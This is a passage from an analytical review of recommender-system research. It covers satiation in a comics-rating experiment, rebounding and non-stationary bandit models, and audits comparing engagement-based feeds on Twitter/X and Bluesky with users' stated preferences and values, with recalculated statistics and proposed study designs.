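The REPEAT group read gag comics first, followed by family, conservative, office and liberal comics. The chart labels in Liu (2023), *Human-Centered Machine Learning*, the doctoral thesis of the study's first author, confirm this order.

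Since each series had a fixed internal order, both groups read the same ten comics from each genre. If enjoyment of a genre depends on neither time nor history, the groups' average scores for it should differ only by chance. For each genre, Leqi and colleagues subtracted the REPEAT group's average score (38 readers) from the CYCLE group's (40 readers). A positive difference means people enjoyed the genre more when other comics came in between.

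| Genre | Difference, all readers | 95% interval | p-value | Daily readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.290 | 0.042 to 0.549 | 0.025 | −0.394 | 0.784 |
| Gag | 0.132 | −0.096 to 0.371 | 0.275 | −0.556 | 0.635 |
| Conservative | 0.445 | 0.158 to 0.744 | 0.004 | −0.694 | 1.274 |
| Office | 0.047 | −0.196 to 0.290 | 0.694 | −0.647 | 0.552 |
| Liberal | 0.573 | 0.301 to 0.837 | < 0.001 | −0.664 | 1.475 |

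Three differences were significant at the overall level of 0.1 that the researchers chose. At the more usual level of 0.05, only the differences for the two political series would remain significant under Holm's method.

More surprisingly, the last two columns show that the 33 people who read comics daily gave higher scores in the REPEAT order for every genre, while the 45 who read them less often gave higher scores in the CYCLE order. Leqi and colleagues report that all ten differences are significant. They suggest that light readers may want variety because they are still exploring what they like, or that the two kinds of reader get tired of things at different rates.

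### Recalculating the uncertainty

The paper's intervals and p-values are hard to reconcile with its description of how the researchers obtained them. The calculations below don't appear in the paper and use only the published figures.

A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide. The interval for family comics is 0.507 wide, so its standard error is 0.507 / 3.92 ≈ 0.129. The difference of 0.290 is 2.24 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.025, the same as the published value. The same calculation gives 0.27 for gag comics, 0.003 for conservative ones and 0.70 for office ones, all close to the published values.

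The intervals and p-values shouldn't agree so closely. Leqi and colleagues resampled single ratings to get the intervals but say they shuffled whole participants to get the p-values. The two methods would agree only if one person's ratings were no more alike than ratings by different people.

Other figures in the paper suggest that people differed a lot in how generously they rated. The average total for the fifty comics was 316.5 in the CYCLE group, with a "95% confidence interval" from 216 to 417. This range makes sense if it covers about 95% of the participants. It can't be an interval for the average, because participants' mean scores would then have a standard deviation of 6.5 points per comic, which can hardly exceed 4 on a scale from 1 to 9. If the range does cover participants, their mean scores had a standard deviation of about 1.03 points in the CYCLE group and 1.15 in the REPEAT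 group. If each person's ratings had been independent, the standard deviation of these means would have been only about 0.26.

On this reading, the standard error of the overall difference between the two orders is

√(1.03² / 40 + 1.15² / 38) ≈ 0.25

The overall difference is (316.50 − 301.63) / 50 ≈ 0.30 points per comic, or 1.2 standard errors. Its 95% interval is about −0.19 to 0.78, and the p-value is about 0.23. Treating every rating as independent would reduce the standard error to 0.06 and make the same difference appear highly significant.

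The figures also imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.34, which roughly doubles the standard error for a single genre with ten ratings per person. The p-values then rise to about 0.04 for liberal comics, 0.14 for conservative ones and 0.27 for family ones. None of these is significant under Holm's method even at an overall level of 0.1, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.02. The real p-values may be even higher, because a person's ratings within one genre are probably more alike than their ratings overall.

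One explanation is that the software shuffled ratings when it should have shuffled people. This can't be confirmed from the published figures, but Leqi and colleagues have made the scores and their code public, so anyone can rerun the permutation test on the participants' averages and see whether the p-values change.

The evidence for a contrast between daily and less frequent readers is stronger. Averaged over the five genres, the difference was −0.59 for daily readers and 0.94 for the others. Assuming the same spread between people as before, this gap of 1.54 has a standard error of about 0.50. At three standard errors, the gap is large enough to deserve a follow-up study. If it is real, an overall difference close to zero could be the average of strong and opposite reactions.

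However, the researchers made this split to understand a result they already had, and other splits might have looked just as interesting. The five negative differences among daily readers also come from the same 33 people, so they aren't five separate confirmations. If the 16 daily readers in the REPEAT group happened to rate more generously than the 17 in the CYCLE group, the difference would be negative for every genre.

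The scores over time give some idea of which explanation is more likely. Among less frequent readers, the gap between the two orders widened during the session, as it should if they were getting tired of the repetition. Among daily readers, the gap stayed roughly the same. A chance difference in how generously readers scored would produce a steady gap, so the evidence that daily readers like repetition is weaker than the evidence that less frequent readers tire of it.

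### Telling fatigue from satiation

Even a real difference for one genre could mean that people were tired of reading comics in general, rather than of that genre. Leqi and colleagues list this as a limitation, because few people read fifty comics at a time.

General fatigue can produce differences between the orders because the genres appeared at different points in the session. The table shows what would happen if each comic, whatever its genre, lowered enjoyment of later comics by 0.01 points, or about half a point over the whole session.

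| Genre | Average position, CYCLE | Average position, REPEAT | Difference due to fatigue | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gag | 24.5 | 5.5 | −0.19 | 0.132 |
| Family | 23.5 | 15.5 | −0.08 | 0.290 |
| Conservative | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0 | 0.445 |
| Office | 26.5 | 35.5 | 0.09 | 0.047 |
| Liberal | 27.5 | 45.5 | 0.18 | 0.573 |

The REPEAT group read the liberal cartoons last, when they were most tired. Fatigue alone would make it look as if people enjoyed those cartoons less when they read them in a row. This group read the gag comics first, so fatigue would have the opposite effect there and could hide real satiation. The rate of fatigue that best fits the five observed differences is about 0.007 points per comic. Correcting for it would lower the difference for liberal comics to 0.445 and raise the difference for gag comics to 0.267, but the estimated rate is very rough because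 it comes from five noisy numbers.

Steady fatigue can't explain the difference for conservative cartoons, because their average position was the same in both orders. It can't explain the overall difference of 0.30 either. Both groups read fifty comics, so the effects of position alone add up to the same total in both orders. The overall difference is therefore the cleaner test of satiation, although with so few people it could also be due to chance.

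Fatigue and satiation both violate stationarity. When people are tired of one genre (satiation), the app should switch to another. Switching doesn't help with fatigue, because people are tired of everything and the best genre is still the best, so the most useful thing the app can do is let them stop.

### Comparing total scores with hindsight satisfaction

The other five conditions gave participants more varied sequences. Explore-then-commit is the explore-first algorithm. UCB ("upper confidence bound") picks the genre with the highest average score plus a bonus that is larger for genres it has tried less. Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for each genre, based on the scores so far, and picks the genre with the highest draw. Epsilon-greedy picks the genre with the highest average score 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The algorithms learned only from the current participant's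 scores, whereas commercial recommenders often also learn from other users.

| Condition | People | Average total score | Said the comics captured their preferences | Would rather choose for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.49 | 76.92% | 58.97% |
| UCB | 40 | 323.70 | 75.00% | 50.00% |
| Chose their own genres | 74 | 319.36 | 81.08% | 71.62% |
| CYCLE | 40 | 316.50 | 77.50% | 62.50% |
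| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.37 | 72.73% | 68.18% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 41 | 307.59 | 80.49% | 58.54% |
| REPEAT | 38 | 301.63 | 63.16% | 65.79% |

If rewards are additive, a group with a higher cumulative reward should also be more satisfied afterwards. UCB readers had a higher cumulative reward than people who chose their own genres, but fewer of them said the comics had captured their preferences. Leqi and colleagues conclude that designers should consider more than cumulative reward, but they stress that this part of the study is exploratory.

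The sample is far too small to show that the two measures really disagree. UCB's 4.3-point lead in totals has a standard error of about 11 points, and its 6-percentage-point deficit in satisfaction has a standard error of about 8. If the true differences were as large as the observed ones, a study would need about 730 people per group to have 80% power to detect the difference in satisfaction, and about 2,500 per group for the difference in totals. The REPEAT group came last on both measures, as expected if rewards are additive.

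Only the REPEAT group was significantly less satisfied than the people who chose for themselves (published p < 0.01). In the REPEAT group, 24 of 38 people were satisfied, compared with 60 of the 74 who chose for themselves. An ordinary two-sided test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons the researchers made.

The question also complicates the comparison, because people who picked the genres would be criticising their own choices if they said no to "captured your preferences". A comic can also match someone's taste perfectly without being much fun.

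The published data allow a better test of additivity than comparing seven averages. A researcher could check whether people with higher totals were more likely to say yes than others in the same condition, and whether the most enjoyable comic or the last few predicted the answer better than the total did. People's memories may well affect their answers. After the study, participants looked at three comics they had read and said whether they had given each one at least five points. They were right only 58% of the time in the REPEAT group and 69% to 77% in the others.

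The table doesn't reliably show which algorithm is best either. Explore-then-commit had the highest total, even though it explored for only ⌊0.5 × 50^(2/3)⌋ = 6 rounds. With five genres, it showed each reader one comic from each genre and a second from one of them, so a single weak comic could rule out a genre that the reader would have loved.

It is unclear what the algorithm did next. According to the main text, it kept recommending the genre that had done best in those six rounds. If so, these readers saw 44 comics in a row from one series and still gave the highest scores, which would suggest that people tire slowly of a genre they like. But the formula in the appendix keeps updating the averages, so the algorithm would switch whenever another genre's average became the highest. In that case, it is nearly the same as epsilon-greedy without the random picks.

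Those random picks would have replaced only about four of the fifty comics with ones from another genre. Even if each replacement scored two points lower, the total would drop by about 7 points, yet the two algorithms' totals differ by 17. If chance can produce most of a 17-point gap between similar algorithms, it can also produce the 15-point gap between the two fixed orders, CYCLE and REPEAT.

Two of the other algorithms differed from their textbook versions. The study used UCB's usual exploration bonus, which is meant for rewards between 0 and 1, with scores from 1 to 9, so the algorithm explored less than the theory requires. The study's Thompson sampling drew a single possible rating for each genre, whereas the standard version draws a possible average rating. Single ratings vary much more than averages, so the algorithm would have kept switching genres even after learning which one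 the reader preferred.

### What psychologists know about satiation

The weak evidence from the comics experiment doesn't make stationarity likely. Psychologists have studied satiation, or hedonic decline, for decades. Galak and Redden's review, *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (2018), concludes that repeated exposure typically reduces enjoyment. It groups the causes into physiological feedback, changes in perception, and self-reflection. Physiological feedback explains why people stop wanting cake but has little to do with comics. Self-reflection could matter a lot, because someone who notices that she has read eight office jokes may enjoy the ninth less for that reason. If so, it matters whether the platform's categories are the ones users notice.

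Most of this evidence comes from more extreme repetition than a recommender normally causes. ISSEP's *Bored?*, an article on an existential psychology website, describes typical experiments in which people replay the same game or rewatch the same video. A recommender usually shows different items of the same kind, such as ten different cooking videos or new jokes in a familiar style. Enjoyment probably declines more slowly when the items differ, so a study needs longer sequences or more people to detect the decline.

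People also differ in how they tire of things. Galak, Kim and Redden (2022), in *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline*, found three patterns: no decline, steady decline, and rapid decline from the start. An average curve could describe hardly anyone. If half the participants stay at 6 and the other half fall from 6 to 4, the average falls to 5, but nobody ends at 5. An algorithm based on the average would change the subject too early for the first half and too late for the second. These individual differences make it more plausible that daily and less frequent comic readers react differently, though the comics study alone doesn't establish it.

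### Bandit models in which enjoyment falls and recovers

Bandit models with changing rewards have long existed, but Leqi and colleagues point out that research on them lacks evidence on whether people's preferences change in this way during a short session. Researchers can test the models' different predictions on participants.

| Model | The reward from one kind of item depends on | What participants' scores should show |
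|---|---|---|
| Rotting bandits | How often the person has seen it in total | A decline that a break doesn't reverse |
| Recharging and delay-dependent bandits | How long ago the person last saw it | The same recovery after a given break, however many items came before |
| Rebounding bandits | A satiation level that builds up and fades | A decline in ever smaller steps, then a gradual recovery |
| Latent linear dynamics | A hidden state that every kind of item can change | Effects of one kind of item on enjoyment of another |

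*Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an advertisement. A person who sees it often stops responding, but it may work better again after a break.

Four of the five researchers behind the comics study had proposed a model of this kind themselves. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give every arm a satiation level s:

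s(t) = γ × (s(t − 1) + u(t − 1)) + noise

reward(t) = b − λ × s(t)

Here u is 1 if the algorithm picked that arm in the given round and 0 if it didn't, and b is the reward from a fresh user. The retention factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that carries over to the next round. The factor λ sets how strongly satiation lowers enjoyment.

The following table shows the model's predictions, without noise, for two imaginary readers who both start at 6.40. The first recovers quickly from repetition (γ = 0.5, λ = 0.4) and the second recovers slowly (γ = 0.9, λ = 0.15).

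| Score for a comic of the same genre | Fast recovery | Slow recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First comic | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Second in a row | 6.20 | 6.27 |
| Tenth in a row | 6.00 | 5.57 |
| After ten in a row, then five from other genres | 6.39 | 5.88 |
| Average of ten in a row | 6.08 | 5.93 |
| Average of ten, showing every fifth comic | 6.39 | 6.24 |

The two averages differ by 0.31 for both readers, about the same as the overall difference between CYCLE and REPEAT. But an app could return to the genre after five comics for the first reader and would have to wait much longer for the second. These averages alone can't distinguish the two readers, so an experiment also needs the scores within the run and at least one score after a break.

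When rewards behave like this, an algorithm also has to plan ahead. Suppose a feed has three slots, and a user who has seen neither genre yet would rate comedy 5.75 and travel 5.00. The user satiates on comedy with γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. An algorithm that always picks the best next item shows comedy twice, for ratings of 5.75 and 5.25. Either genre would then get 5.00 in the third slot, so the total is 16.00. Showing comedy, travel and comedy gives 5.75 + 5.00 + 5.50 = 16.25, because the user's enjoyment of comedy partly recovers during the travel video.

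Liu and colleagues prove that if all arms have the same base reward and satiate in the same way, rotating through them is optimal. Otherwise the algorithm has to know γ and λ for each arm. Their algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, learns them by showing each arm repeatedly before it plans. In a real product, this would mean boring new users on purpose. Recruited participants could go through the repetition instead, and the algorithm could start from the resulting estimates at launch.

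The model assumes that satiation with one arm doesn't affect any other. That is doubtful for the comics, since ten conservative cartoons could easily leave someone tired of politics in general. In *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026) study a more general model in which every recommendation changes a hidden state and every reward depends on that state. Their algorithm achieves regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for an earlier method for the same model.

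The proof assumes that the influence of any recommendation fades at a steady rate, so that no one permanently loses interest in a subject. The experiments are numerical, so it is still an open question whether people's enjoyment follows these equations.

Regret also needs a different benchmark here. In the basic model, regret compares the algorithm with the single best arm. If people tire of repeated recommendations, always choosing that arm may be worse than a good rotation, and an algorithm could have no regret by this standard and still bore its users. Leqi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing algorithms with the best adaptive sequence.

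### A better design for testing stationarity

A new study could keep the basic idea of the comics experiment and correct its main weaknesses. Everyone would first read and rate a baseline block of comics from unrelated series, before the software assigns an order. The baseline scores would show whether one group happens to rate more generously than another. They would also make the comparison more precise, so about 108 people per group may be enough to detect an overall difference of 0.3 points.

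The genre order should also vary between participants. In a blocked group like REPEAT, a fifth of the participants would start with gag comics, a fifth with family comics, and so on, and each genre would appear equally often in each of the five blocks. The alternating group would likewise rotate its starting genre. Every genre would then have an average position of 25.5 in both groups, so general fatigue would cancel out between the groups for each genre, not only overall.

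A third group would get the comics in a different random order for each person. Leqi and colleagues mention a random sequence as a useful baseline that their own study lacked. A random order also produces many combinations of run length and time since the last comic of the same kind, and the bandit models differ in how they relate these two quantities to enjoyment. Long runs are rare in a random order, so the blocked group is still necessary. The blocked group should also see one more comic from the first genre halfway through the second block, to measure how quickly enjoyment returns.

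The main analysis would be a single test of the overall difference between blocked and alternating orders, using each participant's average. The curves for individual genres and the comparison between heavy and light users would be secondary. If the researcher cares most about comparing heavy and light users, she should plan for that and recruit enough of each.

A team with a small budget could compare two genres within each person. One genre would appear ten times in a row, in positions 21 to 30, and the other would appear at positions 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 33, 37, 41, 45 and 49, with three further genres filling the gaps. Both sets have an average position of 25.5, so steady fatigue would affect both genres' average ratings equally, as would how generously the person rates. The software would choose at random which of the two genres appears in a row.

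If people's average scores for each genre have a standard deviation of 1.1, and the two averages have a correlation of 0.5, about 106 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 between the genres. However, boredom from the run of ten might also lower scores for the spread-out genre's later comics, which would make the measured effect too small. Comparing that genre's scores before and after the run would give some indication of whether this had happened.

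## Testing whether engagement selects what people say they value

Even if people never tired of anything, a recommender could keep showing them the wrong items. This would happen if engagement were a poor sign of what users value. To test signal validity in an existing product, a researcher can follow four steps:

1. Collect the items that the engagement-based ranking picks for a participant.
2. Collect as many items again from a baseline that ignores engagement.
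3. Mix the two sets in random order and hide which is which.
4. Ask the participant to judge each item, then compare the averages for the two sets.

Mixing the two sets spreads fatigue evenly over both. Hiding which set each item came from keeps people's opinions of algorithms from affecting their answers. Everyone judges both sets, so differences in how generously people judge cancel out.

A reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts a person follows, is a better baseline than a random selection from the whole platform. Almost any ranking would beat the random selection, because most posts on the platform are irrelevant to any one person. The chronological feed already reflects some of the person's own choices, so comparing a ranking with it shows what the ranking adds to those choices.

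### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, ran this test on Twitter (now X) from February 11 to 27, 2023. Their browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each participant's personalised timeline behind an overlay that hid them. At the same time, it fetched the ten newest tweets from the chronological timeline. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both timelines, and participants saw these only once.

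For each tweet, participants said which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If they considered the tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their view of each side. The most important question here was whether they wanted to see similar tweets on Twitter, with answers scored as −1 for "no", 0 for "indifferent" and 1 for "yes".

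The 806 participants could take part once in each of four waves and gave 1,730 usable responses, after attention checks removed another 296. Each person judged both timelines, so excluding someone removes their judgments from both sides of the comparison and can't unbalance the groups.

Milli and colleagues averaged each person's answers for each timeline and ran permutation tests on the paired averages, which are the correct unit of analysis. The table gives eight of the 26 outcomes they preregistered. Positive numbers mean more of that outcome in the engagement-based timeline.

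| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | 0.08 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

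The SD in the last two rows is the spread of participants' averages, about 0.36 points on the scale from −1 to 1, so the overall gain of 0.06 SD is about 0.02 points. Participants wanted more tweets like 64.8% of the algorithm's picks and 62.6% of the chronological ones, and they rejected about 13% of both. For political tweets, they wanted more like 55.7% of the algorithm's picks, compared with 59.8% of the chronological ones, and they rejected 22.0%, compared with 16.2%.

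Rough 95% intervals calculated from the published p-values are 0.01 to 0.12 SD for all tweets and −0.31 to −0.05 SD for political ones. A team that had set 0.2 SD as the smallest worthwhile gain could conclude that the ranking fell short of it. But Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. More engagement therefore came with hardly any increase in stated value for tweets in general and a decrease for political tweets.

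It is harder to blame engagement for the audit's political result because about 77% of participants leaned left, and right-leaning tweets made up 16% of the political tweets in their engagement-based timelines, compared with 8% in the chronological ones. They may have been rejecting their opponents' opinions rather than anger itself.

Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the engagement-based timelines and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter was boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. They made up about 8% of the engagement-based tweets, so if Twitter did boost them, a noticeable part of the timeline didn't depend on predicted engagement. The data are public, so anyone could repeat the analysis without his tweets.

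Finally, the two timelines differed in more than engagement. The median tweet was about 15 hours old in the engagement-based timeline and 92 minutes old in the chronological one. The chronological timeline also favours accounts that post often, such as news agencies. A researcher could better isolate the effect of engagement by comparing tweets of similar age, all from accounts the person follows, with high and low predicted engagement.

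### Ranking tweets by stated preference

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty collected. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement-based timeline.

The timeline ranked by stated preference was less partisan than the engagement-based one, almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines. Because it shows fewer tweets from opponents, ranking by stated preference could show people more of what they already believe. Milli and colleagues contrast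 this with earlier research on Facebook, in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group, defined by race or religion.

A random tie-break often decided which tweet the method left out. Each participant judged about 17.65 different tweets, since 2.35 appeared in both timelines, and wanted to see more like roughly 64% of them. That made about 11 wanted tweets for ten places. Milli and colleagues also tested a version that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. A scale with more than three points would have produced fewer ties and shown more clearly what people wanted most.

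The exercise also can't show that people would be happier with the new timeline. The new timeline scores higher on stated preference by construction, because the same answers were used to select the tweets and to measure their value. Some tweets will have been selected because the participant was in a generous mood. A fair test would use participants' answers from one day to choose tweets for another, then ask them about the new tweets.

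### Personal values and the ranking on X

The platform has changed since 2023. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected posts from accounts they followed and from their ranked "For You" feed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

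The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others. Because all the posts came from followed accounts, this comparison avoids one of the differences between the Twitter timelines, but it also leaves out the posts X recommends from accounts people don't follow.

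Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well the feed matched a person's values. It is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values common in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values the algorithm promoted (95% interval −0.169 to −0.132).

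| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values the algorithm promoted, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The preregistered replication confirmed the mismatch for Democrats and the gap between the parties. For Republicans, it found a slight match where the original study had found a slight mismatch, so the claim that X's ranking works against its users' values is well supported only for Democrats.

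The lower rows suggest an explanation. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but when they replied, they were often arguing. In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement events in the study, so if each reply counted 27 and every other event counted 1, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the total. An algorithm with such weights could learn to show people posts that provoke them, collect more replies, and then show more posts of that kind.

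The evidence for this loop is thin. Epstein and colleagues had labels for 961 engagement events from 149 people, probably including only about 65 replies, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. Stanford HAI's account of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern.

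A bigger limitation for a test of signal validity is that participants did not rate the posts. Someone who puts caring at the top of a questionnaire may still prefer to read jokes or football news. When asked what they thought the algorithm promoted, participants described values slightly in line with their own (0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans). They may have missed a real mismatch, or the mismatch may matter less to them as readers than it appears to from the labels. Asking them to rate some posts would have helped settle this.

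### Changing the feed that people use

The studies so far describe feeds that a platform had already ranked. A stronger design assigns people to different rankings at random and lets them use the product normally. Bluesky, a social network that allows outsiders to build feeds, makes this possible without the company's help. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reported such an experiment in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, 2,000 users had one of three feeds:

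- an engagement-based feed resembling those on large platforms
- a reverse-chronological feed
- a "diversified" feed that showed fewer posts from people who post extremely often, fewer toxic posts, and more that were likely to lead to constructive discussion

The engagement-based feed increased political content and moral outrage by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. After the election, users of the diversified feed reported in weekly surveys that they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. The university gives no figure for this difference.

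This is the most realistic of these designs, since people reported on weeks of ordinary use instead of single posts on a survey page. However, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The experiment therefore shows that a feed can be more enjoyable without a loss of engagement, not that engagement and enjoyment pull in opposite directions. The diversified feed also changed several things at once, and any of them could have made the difference. (Other researchers ran a seven-week experiment on X itself.)

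A feed can also start from what users say they value. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, had the language model GPT-4o score every post from 0 to 6 on each of the same 19 values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

where w is the weight and v is how strongly the post expresses the value. Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points, and one that scores 0 and 6 gets −3, so it sinks to the bottom.

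In the first experiment, 141 people compared two unlabeled versions of their own X feed side by side. One kept X's ranking, while the other moved posts expressing one of the person's most important values to the top. Participants correctly identified which feed contained more of that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 100% for the preservation of nature to 47.1% for avoiding upsetting others.

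In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, and found it harder to recognise their feed as they combined more values. The new rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.06 with X's own, which means the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from unrelated rankings.

Someone could correctly identify the feed about humility and still find it dull, so recognising a feed doesn't show that they prefer it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues first needed to show that the method does what users ask of it. The same blind comparison could also test preference if participants said which feed they would rather read. All the posts also came from the "For You" feed, so X's algorithm had already filtered them.

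### Dividing ten coins among posts

A mock feed costs much less than a browser extension and lets the researcher record behaviour and judgement in one sitting. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave people aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react to them as they normally would. The participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

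Having only ten coins forces people to set priorities, whereas they can say yes to every tweet. But Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if she reacted to a low-quality post and gave that type of post no more than one coin. A person who spread her ten coins as evenly as possible among the eight posts would give only one coin to six of them, so she could count as having a gap without objecting to low-quality news.

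The study can't show how common the gap is either, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had experienced it and excluded the four who hadn't. The final sample was 20. In the interviews, participants arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an imaginary young adult, then compared it with the same posts ranked by engagement. They found their own feed more satisfying, but this may partly be because people tend to like what they have just made.

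These feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement-based one, unlike the timelines that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences. The participants chose for somebody else from a deliberately balanced set, and recommending opposing views to another person is easier than reading them.

### Models of impulse and temptation

The two-systems model of Kleinberg and colleagues explains why people may stay longer than they want to. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item they choose. Each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really gets out of it, and a temptation value v, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the item with the highest choice score and later rates it according to a feedback score:

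choice score = λ(C) × u + (1 − λ(C)) × v

feedback score = λ(F) × u + (1 − λ(F)) × v

The two weights, λ(C) and λ(F), lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that λ(F) is larger, because people think more about enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. The user can also do something else, such as open another app. The table shows an invented example with λ(C) = 0.4 and λ(F) = 0.8.

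| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Travel series | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Celebrity clips | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

If the platform recommends all three videos, the user watches the clips and gains 3. An algorithm that learns from choices would estimate that she likes clips best. One that learns from ratings would recommend only the documentary, but then she opens the other app and gains 1. Recommending only the travel series is best, because she watches it and gains 6. Similarly, one of the researchers kept a mailed DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months, returned it unwatched, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

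Temptation also affects ratings in this model. If λ(F) were 0.5, the clips would have a feedback score of 6.0 and the documentary 5.0, so ratings would mislead the platform just as choices do. The model assumes that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate than when they choose, and a blind comparison of ratings can't test that assumption.

Anwar and colleagues say their model suits services like YouTube and Netflix better than feeds like X, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it. For a video service, a researcher should therefore measure both what participants think of each item and whether they would start it. For a feed, measuring only what participants think of each post comes closer to being enough.

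Some evidence suggests that the answer also depends on which judgement the researcher asks for. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. With the second kind, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. The study would therefore have favoured a different algorithm depending on whether it asked only about enjoyment or only about time well spent. A team has to decide which judgement its reward signal is supposed to represent before it can say whether the signal is valid.

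### The case for trusting behaviour

Many economists would read the same results as a reason to doubt what people say they value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economics usually gives priority to revealed preferences, because stated ones may fail to predict behaviour or may reflect demand effects. A person who says she doesn't want angry political tweets may be describing the reader she would like to be. If she keeps coming back to read them every evening, they may be what she wants.

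Self-image plausibly influences answers about politics and coins for reputable news, but it doesn't fit all the results. If participants in the Twitter audit had only wanted to appear civil, they should have rejected hostility to either side, but the timeline built from their answers kept about as much hostility towards their opponents as before. Although some people may be proud of disliking their opponents, these answers don't look like an attempt to make a good impression on a researcher.

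Surveys also change how people read. Twitter users can scroll past an irritating tweet in a second, but participants in the audit had to study it and answer questions about it. The paper lists the question about wanting such tweets last, after those about anger and hostility. If participants answered in that order, they had more time to get annoyed by a political tweet before judging it, and they had just thought about whether its author was hostile. This could lower the ratings of angry tweets that people would happily have read in the app. Asking whether participants want such tweets before the other questions, for a random half of the tweets, would show how large this effect is.

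Return visits are better evidence for the behavioural view than clicks, because they leave people time to reconsider. Twitter users could also switch to the chronological timeline if they disliked the ranked one. But people return out of habit or because their friends are there, and many never change a default setting. In the model of Anwar and colleagues, temptation can drive even the choice to open the app.

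Survey answers and return visits may conflict less than this debate suggests. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that ranking with survey answers about individual posts can improve retention. We would not expect this if the answers reflected only how people like to see themselves. Companies have a commercial interest in such findings, but they also have reason to drop a survey that drives users away.

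### Designs that could separate the two explanations

Self-image affects each of these designs differently, and in most cases an additional measure would help to show how much.

| Design | How self-image could distort it | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Judging mixed tweets | People reject tweets they would gladly read | Let the answers change the person's real feed |
| Comparing a values questionnaire with a feed | People list admirable values, whatever they like to read | Ratings of the posts |
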